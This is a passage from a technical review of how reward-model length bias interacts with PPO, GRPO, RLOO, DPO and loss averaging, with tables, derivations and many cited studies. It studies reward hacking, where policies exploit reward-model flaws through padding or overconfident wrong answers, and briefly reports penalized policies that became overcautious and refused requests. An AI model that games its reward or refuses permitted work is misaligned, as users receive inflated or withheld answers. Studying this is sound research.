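Fein and colleagues instead removed a direction associated with padded answers from the reward model's hidden states. This reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. When the reward models chose the best of 64 responses, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected choices for four of the five models. Both tests selected among existing responses, so they don't show how a policy trained on the corrected scores would behave.

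### When correcting length changes something else

A length correction may leave the policy free to exploit another flaw in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO on scores from a Skywork reward model, using length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each.

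| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses without affecting multiple-choice accuracy. But on open-ended questions, the policy gave more wrong answers and stated slightly more confidence in them. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, and the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

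The researchers conclude that optimization shifted from length to expressed confidence. This is plausible because reward models often favour confident wording. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A length penalty also encourages the policy to drop expressions of uncertainty, since they add length.

The cause of the damage is less clear. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the increase in calibration error came from wrong answers. The researchers didn't test whether confidence became a more important source of reward during training. Unpenalized training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. The stronger penalty took the average 22 tokens below its starting point and may have removed useful content. The drop in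 accuracy also varied widely, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52 at the stronger penalty.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, did not change significantly. A change was plausible because, in 14,375 responses to posts about personal conflicts, those endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correlation between two features in existing responses therefore doesn't guarantee that training that changes one will also change the other.

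### Why tests on fixed responses can miss the shift

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a shift can arise. Suppose the reward adds $a$ points per unit of length and $b$ per unit of confidence, and both are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses. The best policy's average confidence then changes by

$$\frac{a\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}) + b\,\text{Var}(\text{confidence})}{\beta}.$$

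If longer responses tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative, and rewarding length lowers confidence. Setting $a$ to zero removes this effect, so confidence rises even though the reward for it, $b$, is unchanged. If $a$ starts at 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the covariance is −0.3, confidence rises by 0.3 units.

The covariance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a fixed set of test responses may not reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four cases that share a reward, a correction and a test set but differ in the starting policy. In one case, the correction improves the policy without side effects. In another, quality improves but another bias grows. Quality falls in the other two, and in one of them another bias also grows. No score computed from the shared test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes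 the true quality of every response.

Measuring quality and other relevant features in the trained policies' responses does distinguish them. The researchers surveyed 30 studies of corrections for length and other biases, and none reported enough of these measurements to rule out a shift. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, two of which were found in the researchers' own tests of the methods.

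The GRPO experiment had no value model, but PPO carries the same risk because the best policy depends on the reward and the KL penalty, not on how training estimates advantages. Lamparth and colleagues cite PPO runs with a length penalty in which response quality still declined late in training as the policy became too cautious and began refusing requests. The evidence for this shift consists of examples and includes no measured comparison with unpenalized runs.

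### When longer answers are better

Longer answers sometimes deserve higher rewards, because a complete answer may need more words. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward scores rise with length when the added text contains information, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. They also describe two corrections for length that more than doubled reward models' error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. One was the balancing method that Singhal and colleagues had tried. In PPO, it cut responses from 198 tokens to 125, and a judge model chose the original policy's responses more often than the shorter ones.

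Each way of controlling for useful length has a weakness. Comparing responses of equal length, as Singhal and colleagues did, misses the value of content that needs extra space. Padding a correct answer, as Fein and colleagues did, isolates wordiness, but it requires questions with known answers and does little to show how much detail an explanation should have. Length-adjusted win rates cover open-ended requests, but the adjustment is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which the same model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was instructed to write shorter or longer responses.

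Separate ratings for different qualities can show what the extra words contribute. In another GRPO experiment that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the reward came from checklists that mostly tested whether a response included certain content. Responses grew longer, and judges who did not see the checklists rated them about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

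## Group-based and preference training with length-biased rewards

GRPO, RLOO and DPO train a policy without a value model, but removing the value model doesn't change the reward model or the preference data, either of which may still favour long answers. If value models were the main cause of verbosity drift, these methods should largely avoid it.

### What the group average cancels

Take the reward $R_i = Q_i + cT_i$ again, a quality term plus a bonus $c$ for every token. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, subtracting the group average gives

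$$R_i - \bar R = (Q_i - \bar Q) + c\,(T_i - \bar T).$$

The average bonus $c\bar T$ cancels, but each response keeps $c$ times the difference between its length and the average. RLOO, which averages only the other responses, multiplies the whole expression by $G/(G-1)$, so the relative weights of quality and length stay the same.

At $\lambda = 1$, an accurate value model leaves almost the same length term, $c\,(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid s_0])$, at the first token. The group average estimates this expected length from a sample, so the average push towards longer answers is the same with both methods.

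The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO training in which a language model judge compared each response with a fixed alternative. Such judges can be biased towards whichever response comes first, so the developers kept the order the same for all responses to a prompt, which made this bias cancel within the group. The judge's bias towards longer responses did not cancel, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer.

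*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) uses a running average of each prompt's past rewards as the baseline, instead of a group average. If the reward included a length bonus, this baseline would subtract the average bonus of earlier responses, but longer responses would still have higher advantages, as they do with a group average.

### Baselines that weight rewards by length

Some methods deliberately use response length in the baseline. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, replace the group average with

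$$b = \frac{\sum_i T_i R_i}{\sum_i T_i},$$

so that the rewards of long responses count for more. The purpose of this method, OPO, is to reduce noise. Any constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and the constant that minimizes its variance weights each reward by the squared size of that response's gradient. Hao and colleagues assume that different tokens have roughly orthogonal gradients of similar size, which makes the squared size proportional to length. If the assumption is wrong, the baseline removes less noise but doesn't bias the update.

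Weaver and Tao (2001) showed in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a reward baseline affects variance without adding bias. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that the optimal baseline is the ordinary average of the group's rewards when the responses come from the current policy and their gradients are about equally large.

The earlier choice between 100 tokens with a reward of 1.1 and 300 tokens with a reward of 1.3 shows why the weighting doesn't remove a length bonus. The length-weighted baseline is 1.25 instead of 1.2, so the advantages are −0.15 and +0.05 instead of −0.1 and +0.1. The expected gradient is

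$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.15) \times (-0.5) = 0.05,$$

exactly as before.

In practice, OPO computes the baseline from the same responses that it evaluates, and this does introduce a small bias. If $b_{-i}$ is the length-weighted average reward of the other responses, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \left(1 - \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}\right)(R_i - b_{-i}).$$

In a group with seven responses of 200 tokens and one of 1,000, the long response supplies 42% of the tokens, so its advantage shrinks by 42%, while each short response's advantage shrinks by only 8%. The policy therefore learns less from long responses, whether they are right or wrong. If reward is unrelated to length, the advantages still average zero at every length, so the policy isn't pushed toward short answers. Using $b_{-i}$ alone as the baseline would remove this shrinkage.

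OPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy in Hao and colleagues' tests, scoring 68.5% versus 68.0% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% versus 50.2% on AIME 2025. The small differences can't be attributed to length weighting alone, because OPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### What division by the standard deviation adds

GRPO's division can turn a negligible length bonus into a strong one. If all responses in a group have the same quality, their rewards differ only through the bonus, and the standard deviation is $c$ times the standard deviation of length, $\sigma_T$. The advantage becomes

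$$\hat A_i = \frac{c\,(T_i - \bar T)}{c\,\sigma_T} = \frac{T_i - \bar T}{\sigma_T}.$$

The size of the bonus has disappeared. In an invented group of four equally good responses, a bonus one hundredth as large produces the same advantages:

| Response length | Before division, c = 0.002 | Before division, c = 0.00002 | After division, either bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.20 | −0.0020 | −1.39 |
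| 180 | −0.04 | −0.0004 | −0.28 |
| 220 | +0.04 | +0.0004 | +0.28 |
| 300 | +0.20 | +0.0020 | +1.39 |

Length affects the advantage less when quality varies more. Suppose quality is unrelated to length and has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the larger bonus and the same spread of lengths, an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.28 to the advantage. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.05, it adds 0.94.

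Rewards of 0 or 1 limit this effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that for groups of eight with such rewards, the division changes their relative weight by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards, the factor can be much larger. In the paper's recommendation task, an item that one of 40 people named could get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named, though the paper describes this as a worst case.

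Advantages stay bounded even when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, because the differences in reward shrink along with the standard deviation. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed about 1.73. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that advantages explode in this case, which is not quite right, although the effect of a given difference in reward does grow without limit as the standard deviation shrinks.

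The same amplification applies to random errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that for a given amount of reward noise, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. Random errors tend to average out over many prompts, but a consistent length preference is harder to remove because it pushes updates in the same direction each time.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO without the division, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model. Removing it raised the policy's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% and its length-controlled win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. These similar gains suggest that the division amplified other errors as well as any length preference, because the length-controlled rate should have gained more if length preference were the main problem. In mathematics,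 where rewards were 0 or 1, removing the division made little difference.

Response lengths in ordinary chat training also show no sign of a large effect from the division. Hu and colleagues used several methods to train another 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on a single reward model. Responses averaged 860 tokens with GRPO and 866 with RLOO, which omits the division.

### Doubled responses under GRPO

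Removing the value model doesn't prevent length drift. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used GRPO to train the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, and average response length roughly doubled. Each reward was the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the difference between the response's score and a reference response's score, so rewards fell between 0 and 1.

Their remedy, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

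$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, T_i/\bar T}.$$

Here $\bar T$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. At $\alpha = 0.33$, the value the researchers used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75. A correct answer half as long gets 0.86, and one twice as long gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Average tokens |
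|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, ordinary GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score by 13.4 points. Rescaling added another 2.2 points and prevented almost all the growth in response length.

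The Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not adjusted for length, so part of GRPO's gain could come from the judge's preference for long answers. The smaller policy's results support this, since its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its starting value. That preference can't explain GR3's lead, because GR3's responses were shorter.

Drift varies between experiments. Responses grew by only 12 tokens in Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO runs without a length penalty. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalize padding, so the growth in the GR3 study may have come partly from extra content or formatting that raised the reward model's scores.

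### Why such a weak penalty works

With a separate length penalty added to the reward, a policy can earn more by shortening a poor answer. Multiplication is supposed to prevent this. If $S_i$ is the length factor, the centred reward is

$$R_i S_i - \overline{RS} = R_i\,(S_i - \bar S) + \bar S\,(R_i - \bar R) - \text{Cov}(R, S),$$

so the reward itself multiplies the length term. The researchers conclude that length control is weak when rewards are low and stronger when they are high.

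That conclusion doesn't always hold when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group earns the same reward $r$, then $r$ cancels and the advantage is $(S_i - \bar S)/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the length factor. A group in which every response earns 0.1 gets the same pressure to be brief as one in which every response earns 0.9.

The division may also explain how GR3 works in chat training, even though $\alpha$ was only 0.00133 and a response twice the average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average one. The sigmoid makes high rewards nearly equal. Once a response beats the reference by 7 points, another point adds about 0.0006 to its reward, less than the 0.0013 it would lose by doubling in length. Dividing by such small differences turns the small penalty into a large training signal.

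This would fit how length changed during GR3 training, rising at first and then falling as rewards levelled off. The researchers explain the pattern less specifically, saying that the policy first improves quality and then removes redundant text. They don't report a run without the division, which would help test the explanation.

In a short trial before the main run, they chose the largest $\alpha$ at which a response with the group's best reward and average length almost always kept an advantage of at least zero. They also dropped groups in which every response had the maximum reward. Longer-than-average responses there get negative advantages however small $\alpha$ is, for the same reason that $c$ disappeared from the earlier example.

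### Ablations and results on other tasks

The researchers also tested additive penalties of several strengths, all of which quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward. In chat training, they tried applying the penalty only to responses whose reward exceeded a threshold. At every threshold, the policy earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO, and its responses became shorter than before training.

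They varied $\alpha$ only in mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 16,531 |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 13,054 |
| GR3, α = 0.1 | 43.2% | 10,759 |
| GR3, α = 0.2 | 45.1% | 10,174 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 |
| GR3, α = 0.5 | 40.5% | 7,923 |
| GR3, α = 1 | 34.9% | 6,316 |

Stronger rescaling kept shortening responses, but accuracy fell once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.33. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GR3 scored 60.1% on the same test, compared with 57.1% for GRPO. On a programming benchmark, GR3 scored slightly lower than GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used about a third fewer tokens.

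An earlier method shows another danger of dividing by a group's spread. It divides each response's excess length by the standard deviation of length in its group, so even a few extra tokens can bring a heavy penalty on easy problems, where lengths are similar. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.5% at the stronger of two settings, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, and its answers left out necessary steps. GR3 instead divides by the average length, which doesn't approach zero when responses become similar in length.

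### PPO and critic-free methods on the same reward

The GR3 study did not include PPO, so it can't show whether a value model would have changed the growth in length. Ahmadian and colleagues did compare methods with and without a value model, using the same reward model for all except DPO. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy on Anthropic's dialogue data:

| Method | Value model | Average tokens | Win rate |
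|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 16.5 | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 and no clipping | Yes | 39.1 | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with an average past reward as baseline | No | 47.2 | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four responses | No | 60.6 | 64.1% |
| DPO | No | 104.4 | 61.9% |

The methods without a value model produced the longest responses. But PPO was also much worse at raising the reward, so its short responses may simply reflect poor training. The two methods with a value model differ in response length by a factor of more than two, which suggests that $\lambda$ and other settings also matter.

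PPO can also produce strong drift in response length. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on raw reward scores. Its average response length on AlpacaEval rose from 899 to 2,008, while its win rate fell almost to zero. With the sigmoid reward that the GR3 study later adopted, the average length was 1,207 and the length-controlled win rate was 70.8%.

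The sigmoid helped GRPO less, which Fu and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis that a more stable value model is an important source of the sigmoid's benefits. Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. The sigmoid is almost a straight line over a narrow range of scores, so this division undoes most of its flattening. This may be why GRPO doubled response length in the GR3 study even with the sigmoid.

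With other rewards, both PPO and GRPO can shorten responses. In a reasoning experiment in *NGRPO* (2025), evaluation responses became steadily shorter with both methods. A direct test would involve training with PPO and GRPO on the same reward model that favours length, reporting response lengths for both, and comparing them at equal reward. Searches up to December 2026 found no such experiment.

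### DPO's sum over tokens

DPO learns from fixed preference pairs without any baseline, and its implicit reward for a response is a sum over tokens:

$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If training has made every token about 1% more likely, each term is about 0.01. The sum is about 1 for a 100-token response and 3 for a 300-token one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the longer response has an implicit reward about 0.2 higher, although both have the same average per token. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, replaces the sum with an average because of this kind of length effect. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO training is sensitive to length, and its correction shortened responses by 10% to 40%.

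However, the sum doesn't always favour long responses. If the tokens have become less likely, a longer response gets a lower implicit reward. The sum also follows from the theory, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Averaging may work better in practice, but the loss then no longer corresponds to the original reward with a KL penalty.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of the problem. In its dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. Most of this growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

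They added $\alpha(T_{\text{chosen}} - T_{\text{rejected}})$ to the reward difference inside DPO's loss, where $\alpha$ is again a penalty strength. When the preferred response is longer, this term supplies part of the required difference, so the pair changes the policy less than it would if the preferred response were shorter. This kept responses much closer to their original length. At matched lengths, the win rate was up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

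Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward correlated little with length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the policy's own responses. They conclude that DPO exploits errors in its implicit reward on responses unlike the training data. Lamparth and colleagues found that in 11 of 12 settings with the length penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance.

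The correlation has a simpler explanation. On text sampled from the policy, the average log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer responses therefore tend to have a larger summed log ratio under any policy that has moved away from its reference model, even if training never favoured length. We can't tell from the correlation alone what made the responses longer.

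### Newer tests of DPO

Experiments that change the loss or the labels are more informative. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained policies on human preferences with three random seeds. DPO made responses 96 tokens longer at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. SamPO, a variant that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, increased length more than DPO did, by 38% and 7% respectively. If the growth had come mainly from summing over unequal numbers of tokens, SamPO should have reduced it.

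The penalty that Park and colleagues proposed removed 77% to 89% of the growth in the same tests. But it overcorrected, leaving an implicit reward that favoured shorter responses.

Changing only the preference labels can also change response length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote responses about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from a simple rule that preferred the larger model's response. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favoured longer responses when it labelled the pairs.

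Other results don't rule out an effect of the sum. *GIFT* (2025) combines GRPO's groups with DPO's summed implicit reward, and divides the reward model's score by the square root of response length to counter its length bias. Its 7-billion-parameter policy still averaged 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 for GRPO. Its length-controlled win rate was also higher, at 48.8% against 35.3%, so some of the extra text may have been useful. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sum.

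DPO's response lengths may also drift further because DPO never scores the policy's new responses. PPO and GRPO can make an overlong answer less likely if the reward model gives it a low score, but DPO gets no feedback on lengths outside its data. In role-playing experiments in *CPO* (2025), DPO's responses reached the 128-token limit on average and were longer than those of methods that sample new responses during training. DPO still scored higher than those methods on two benchmarks, but the researchers suspect that the judges' preference for long answers inflated its scores.

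## Length effects from averaging the loss over tokens

The way training code averages the loss can change response length even with no value model and a verifier that ignores length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses in the group:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\ell_{i,t},$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped loss at one token. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so its weight in the update is proportional to $\hat A_i/T_i$. If two answers have the same advantage, a token in a 100-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer.

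### Short correct answers and long wrong ones

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. One partial response already contains an error that makes it certain to fail, and the policy is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or continue to 400. The decision to stop gets a weight of −1/100 and the decision to continue gets −1/400. If $z$ is the logit in favour of continuing, the expected gradient is

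$$0.5 \times (-0.0025) \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.01) \times (-0.5) \approx +0.0019.$$

The policy therefore learns to keep writing after it has failed. If the response were certain to be correct, the signs would flip and the policy would learn to stop. Without the division, both choices get the same weight and the expected gradient is zero.

More generally, if we treat the advantages as fixed, the first update on a new batch is on average the same as an ordinary training update in which each response's score is $\hat A_i/T_i$. Longer responses therefore get a lower score when they are correct and a less negative one when they are wrong.

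Averaging the loss over each response's tokens favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, but it doesn't necessarily raise average length. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so if long and short answers succeed equally often, the two pressures cancel at the start of the response, whatever the success rate. They act mainly once the partial response makes it possible to predict whether the answer will be correct. The clearest sign of the effect would be a widening gap between the lengths of wrong and correct answers.

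### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base language model. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by response length may explain part of the growth.

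Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In code, it adds up the token losses and divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum generation length.

They compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer with both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers on five test sets were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The paper shows these lengths as curves, without exact figures. Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO in two ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

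The paper does give average lengths, in characters, for R1-Zero and the base model it started from. They come from 500 mathematics questions and exclude responses that ran out of space:

| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Dividing the loss by response length should have lengthened wrong answers more than correct ones, but both grew about eightfold. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solves most of the problems that the base model failed, so its wrong answers come from a harder set. Still, the division favours short correct answers, so it is unlikely to be the main reason that correct answers grew so much.

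### The same division in PPO code

PPO's formula adds up the token losses without dividing by response length. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO for language models (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all of them do divide by it. They note that this mismatch existed before GRPO and suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every training example has the same number of tokens, so averaging just divides the loss by a constant.

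PPO can also have the length effect, and a method without a value model can avoid it by changing one line of code, so the effect doesn't come from dropping the value model.

The division also complicates some of the earlier evidence, because it may have contributed to the growth in response length at $\lambda = 1$ in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO. It is less likely to explain why the run at $\lambda = 0.95$ behaved differently, if both runs used the same loss code.

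The division also lets the value model influence length in a way it otherwise would not. At $\lambda = 1$, an error in the value estimate normally cancels out of the average update, but not when a token's weight depends on the final length of the response, because later tokens help determine that length.

For example, suppose the value model overestimates by 1 everywhere, so every advantage is 1 too low. At token 100 the end token has a 1% chance, and responses that continue run to 400 tokens. In 100 samples, the one that stops lowers the end token's logit by 0.99/100, or about 0.0099. The 99 that continue each raise it by 0.01/400, for a total of about 0.0025. The net change is a decrease, so the policy becomes less likely to stop. An overestimate lengthens responses and an underestimate shortens them, as already happens at $\lambda$ below 1 without dividing by response length.

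The code check dates from March 2025, and defaults can change. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) notes that verl averages over all tokens by default.

### The dispute over the sign of the reward

Fatemi and colleagues accept that wrong answers drive up length but argue that Liu and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They point out that as a response gets longer, the sum of its token losses grows along with the token count that divides it. They instead derive the pressure on length from the sign of the reward or advantage.

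At the first update on a batch, every probability ratio is 1, so a response's average loss is $-\hat A_i$ at any length. But the policy learns from the gradient, and averaging still divides the gradient for each decision, such as whether to stop, by the response's length. The extra terms in a longer response concern other tokens, so they don't make up for this.

Their theorem about PPO assumes a single final reward $r$, no discount, and a value estimate that changes by at most $\epsilon$ between neighbouring tokens. It also assumes that $r - V(s_{T-1})$ has the same sign as $r$. For $\lambda$ below 1, the average loss of a long response is then proportional to

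$$-\frac{r - V(s_{T-1})}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

with an error of up to about $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 and $r - V(s_{T-1})$ is −0.5, this comes to 0.1 for a 100-token response and 0.025 for a 400-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative.

The $T$ in this formula comes entirely from averaging the loss over the response. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the final reward reaches only the last few dozen tokens, so its total contribution is about the same for any long response. Summing the losses instead of averaging them would give about 10 at both lengths.

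Another problem is that the error term can exceed the main term when $\epsilon$ is larger than $|r - V(s_{T-1})|/T$. For a 10,000-token response in this example, the theorem guarantees a result only if the value estimate never changes by more than 0.00005 from one token to the next.

At $\lambda = 1$, the theorem's main term doesn't depend on length, but the gradient still favours long wrong answers if the code divides by length. The size of the loss is therefore a poor predictor of what the policy will learn.

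Another of their theorems concerns GRPO. It shows that if a response has a negative advantage and the probabilities of its earlier tokens are held fixed, making its end token less likely reduces the loss. This is true for that response, but other wrong responses continued past the point where it ended, and making their next token less likely makes stopping more likely. If the loss is not averaged over tokens, the two effects cancel on average when the responses have the same advantage. A negative advantage is therefore not enough to lengthen responses, although the theorem is meant to show that it is.

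The last theorem compares two correct responses with equal advantages and no clipping. Under these conditions, GRPO usually reinforces the first token of the shorter response more strongly. The ratio of the two lengths appears in the proof because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so the theorem supports Liu and colleagues' explanation.

The same paper's experiments produced shorter responses, but these have several possible explanations. PPO training on just eight mathematics problems cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on four benchmarks from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks and rose by 12.5 points on science questions. The researchers attribute the shorter responses to positive rewards. But this model's correct answers were already much shorter than its wrong ones, so rewarding correctness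 would favour short responses under any averaging rule.

When the model was trained with GRPO on four problems it couldn't solve, every advantage was zero and its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The paper blames the KL penalty, but that penalty should have kept the policy close to the original model, which wrote long responses, so the cause remains unclear.

Even without the division, PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 can lengthen responses when the value model overestimates the reward, as explained earlier. A negative reward alone is not enough to lengthen them.

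### Training on correct or wrong answers only

If penalties on wrong answers make responses longer, a policy that learns only from correct answers should not show the same growth. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. When the policy learned only from its correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length. With GRPO, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly.

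Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide less direct evidence in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only correct answers and another on only wrong answers, then lowered the response limit in testing from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 5.3 percentage points for the model trained on wrong answers and 3.8 for the one trained on correct answers. On another competition set, it fell by 4.8 and 2.4 points. The larger drops suggest that the model trained on wrong answers relied more on long responses.

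Both experiments changed which answers the policy learned from, but not how the code averaged the loss. They show that learning from wrong answers matters, but the averaging may not be the reason.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports runs that changed how the loss was averaged. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with per-response averaging, its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones and training was unstable. Another method that averages over each response had the same problems. The paper plots this length gap as a share of average length and doesn't list the lengths.

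A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained stably with per-response averaging. The researchers attribute the difference from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to how much response length varied at the start of training. Among responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the average for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only 0.45 times for the reasoning model. When lengths vary more, dividing each response's loss by its length makes the token weights more unequal.

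### Averaging per response, over all tokens or by a constant

DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. The table compares the rules for a group of four responses, two with 100 tokens and two with 400, when all advantages are +1 or −1 and the constant $C$ is 1,000:

| Rule | Divisor | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 400-token answer |
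|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | $G\,T_i$ | 0.0025 | 0.000625 |
| All tokens (DAPO) | $\sum_j T_j$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | $G\,C$ | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

The overall size of the weights acts much like the learning rate, so any length effect depends on whether the weights differ between short and long answers.

All-token averaging leaves a small length effect, because each response's length is part of the total that the loss is divided by. In a group of 16 equally long responses, doubling the length of one lowers its weight per token by about 6%, compared with 50% under per-response averaging. The effect is negligible if the average covers a whole batch of many groups, but averaging one group at a time makes prompts with long responses count for less.

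Published advice conflicts on whether to average the loss over all tokens or within each response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes length bias to all-token averaging and recommends per-response averaging, which it says gives long and short answers equal weight. It also says that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove the bias of all-token averaging, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by each response's length.

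Long responses contribute more terms to the update under all-token averaging. This doesn't create a preference for length, because a token that doesn't affect the reward adds nothing to the update on average.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) averages the loss over all tokens to train a policy that can answer briefly or at length. Averaging per response would have given tokens in the long mode weaker gradients, and this could have steered the policy away from long answers, which it needs for the hardest problems. *λ-GRPO* (2025) makes the length preference a learnable parameter and reports higher accuracy on mathematics than with fixed rules.

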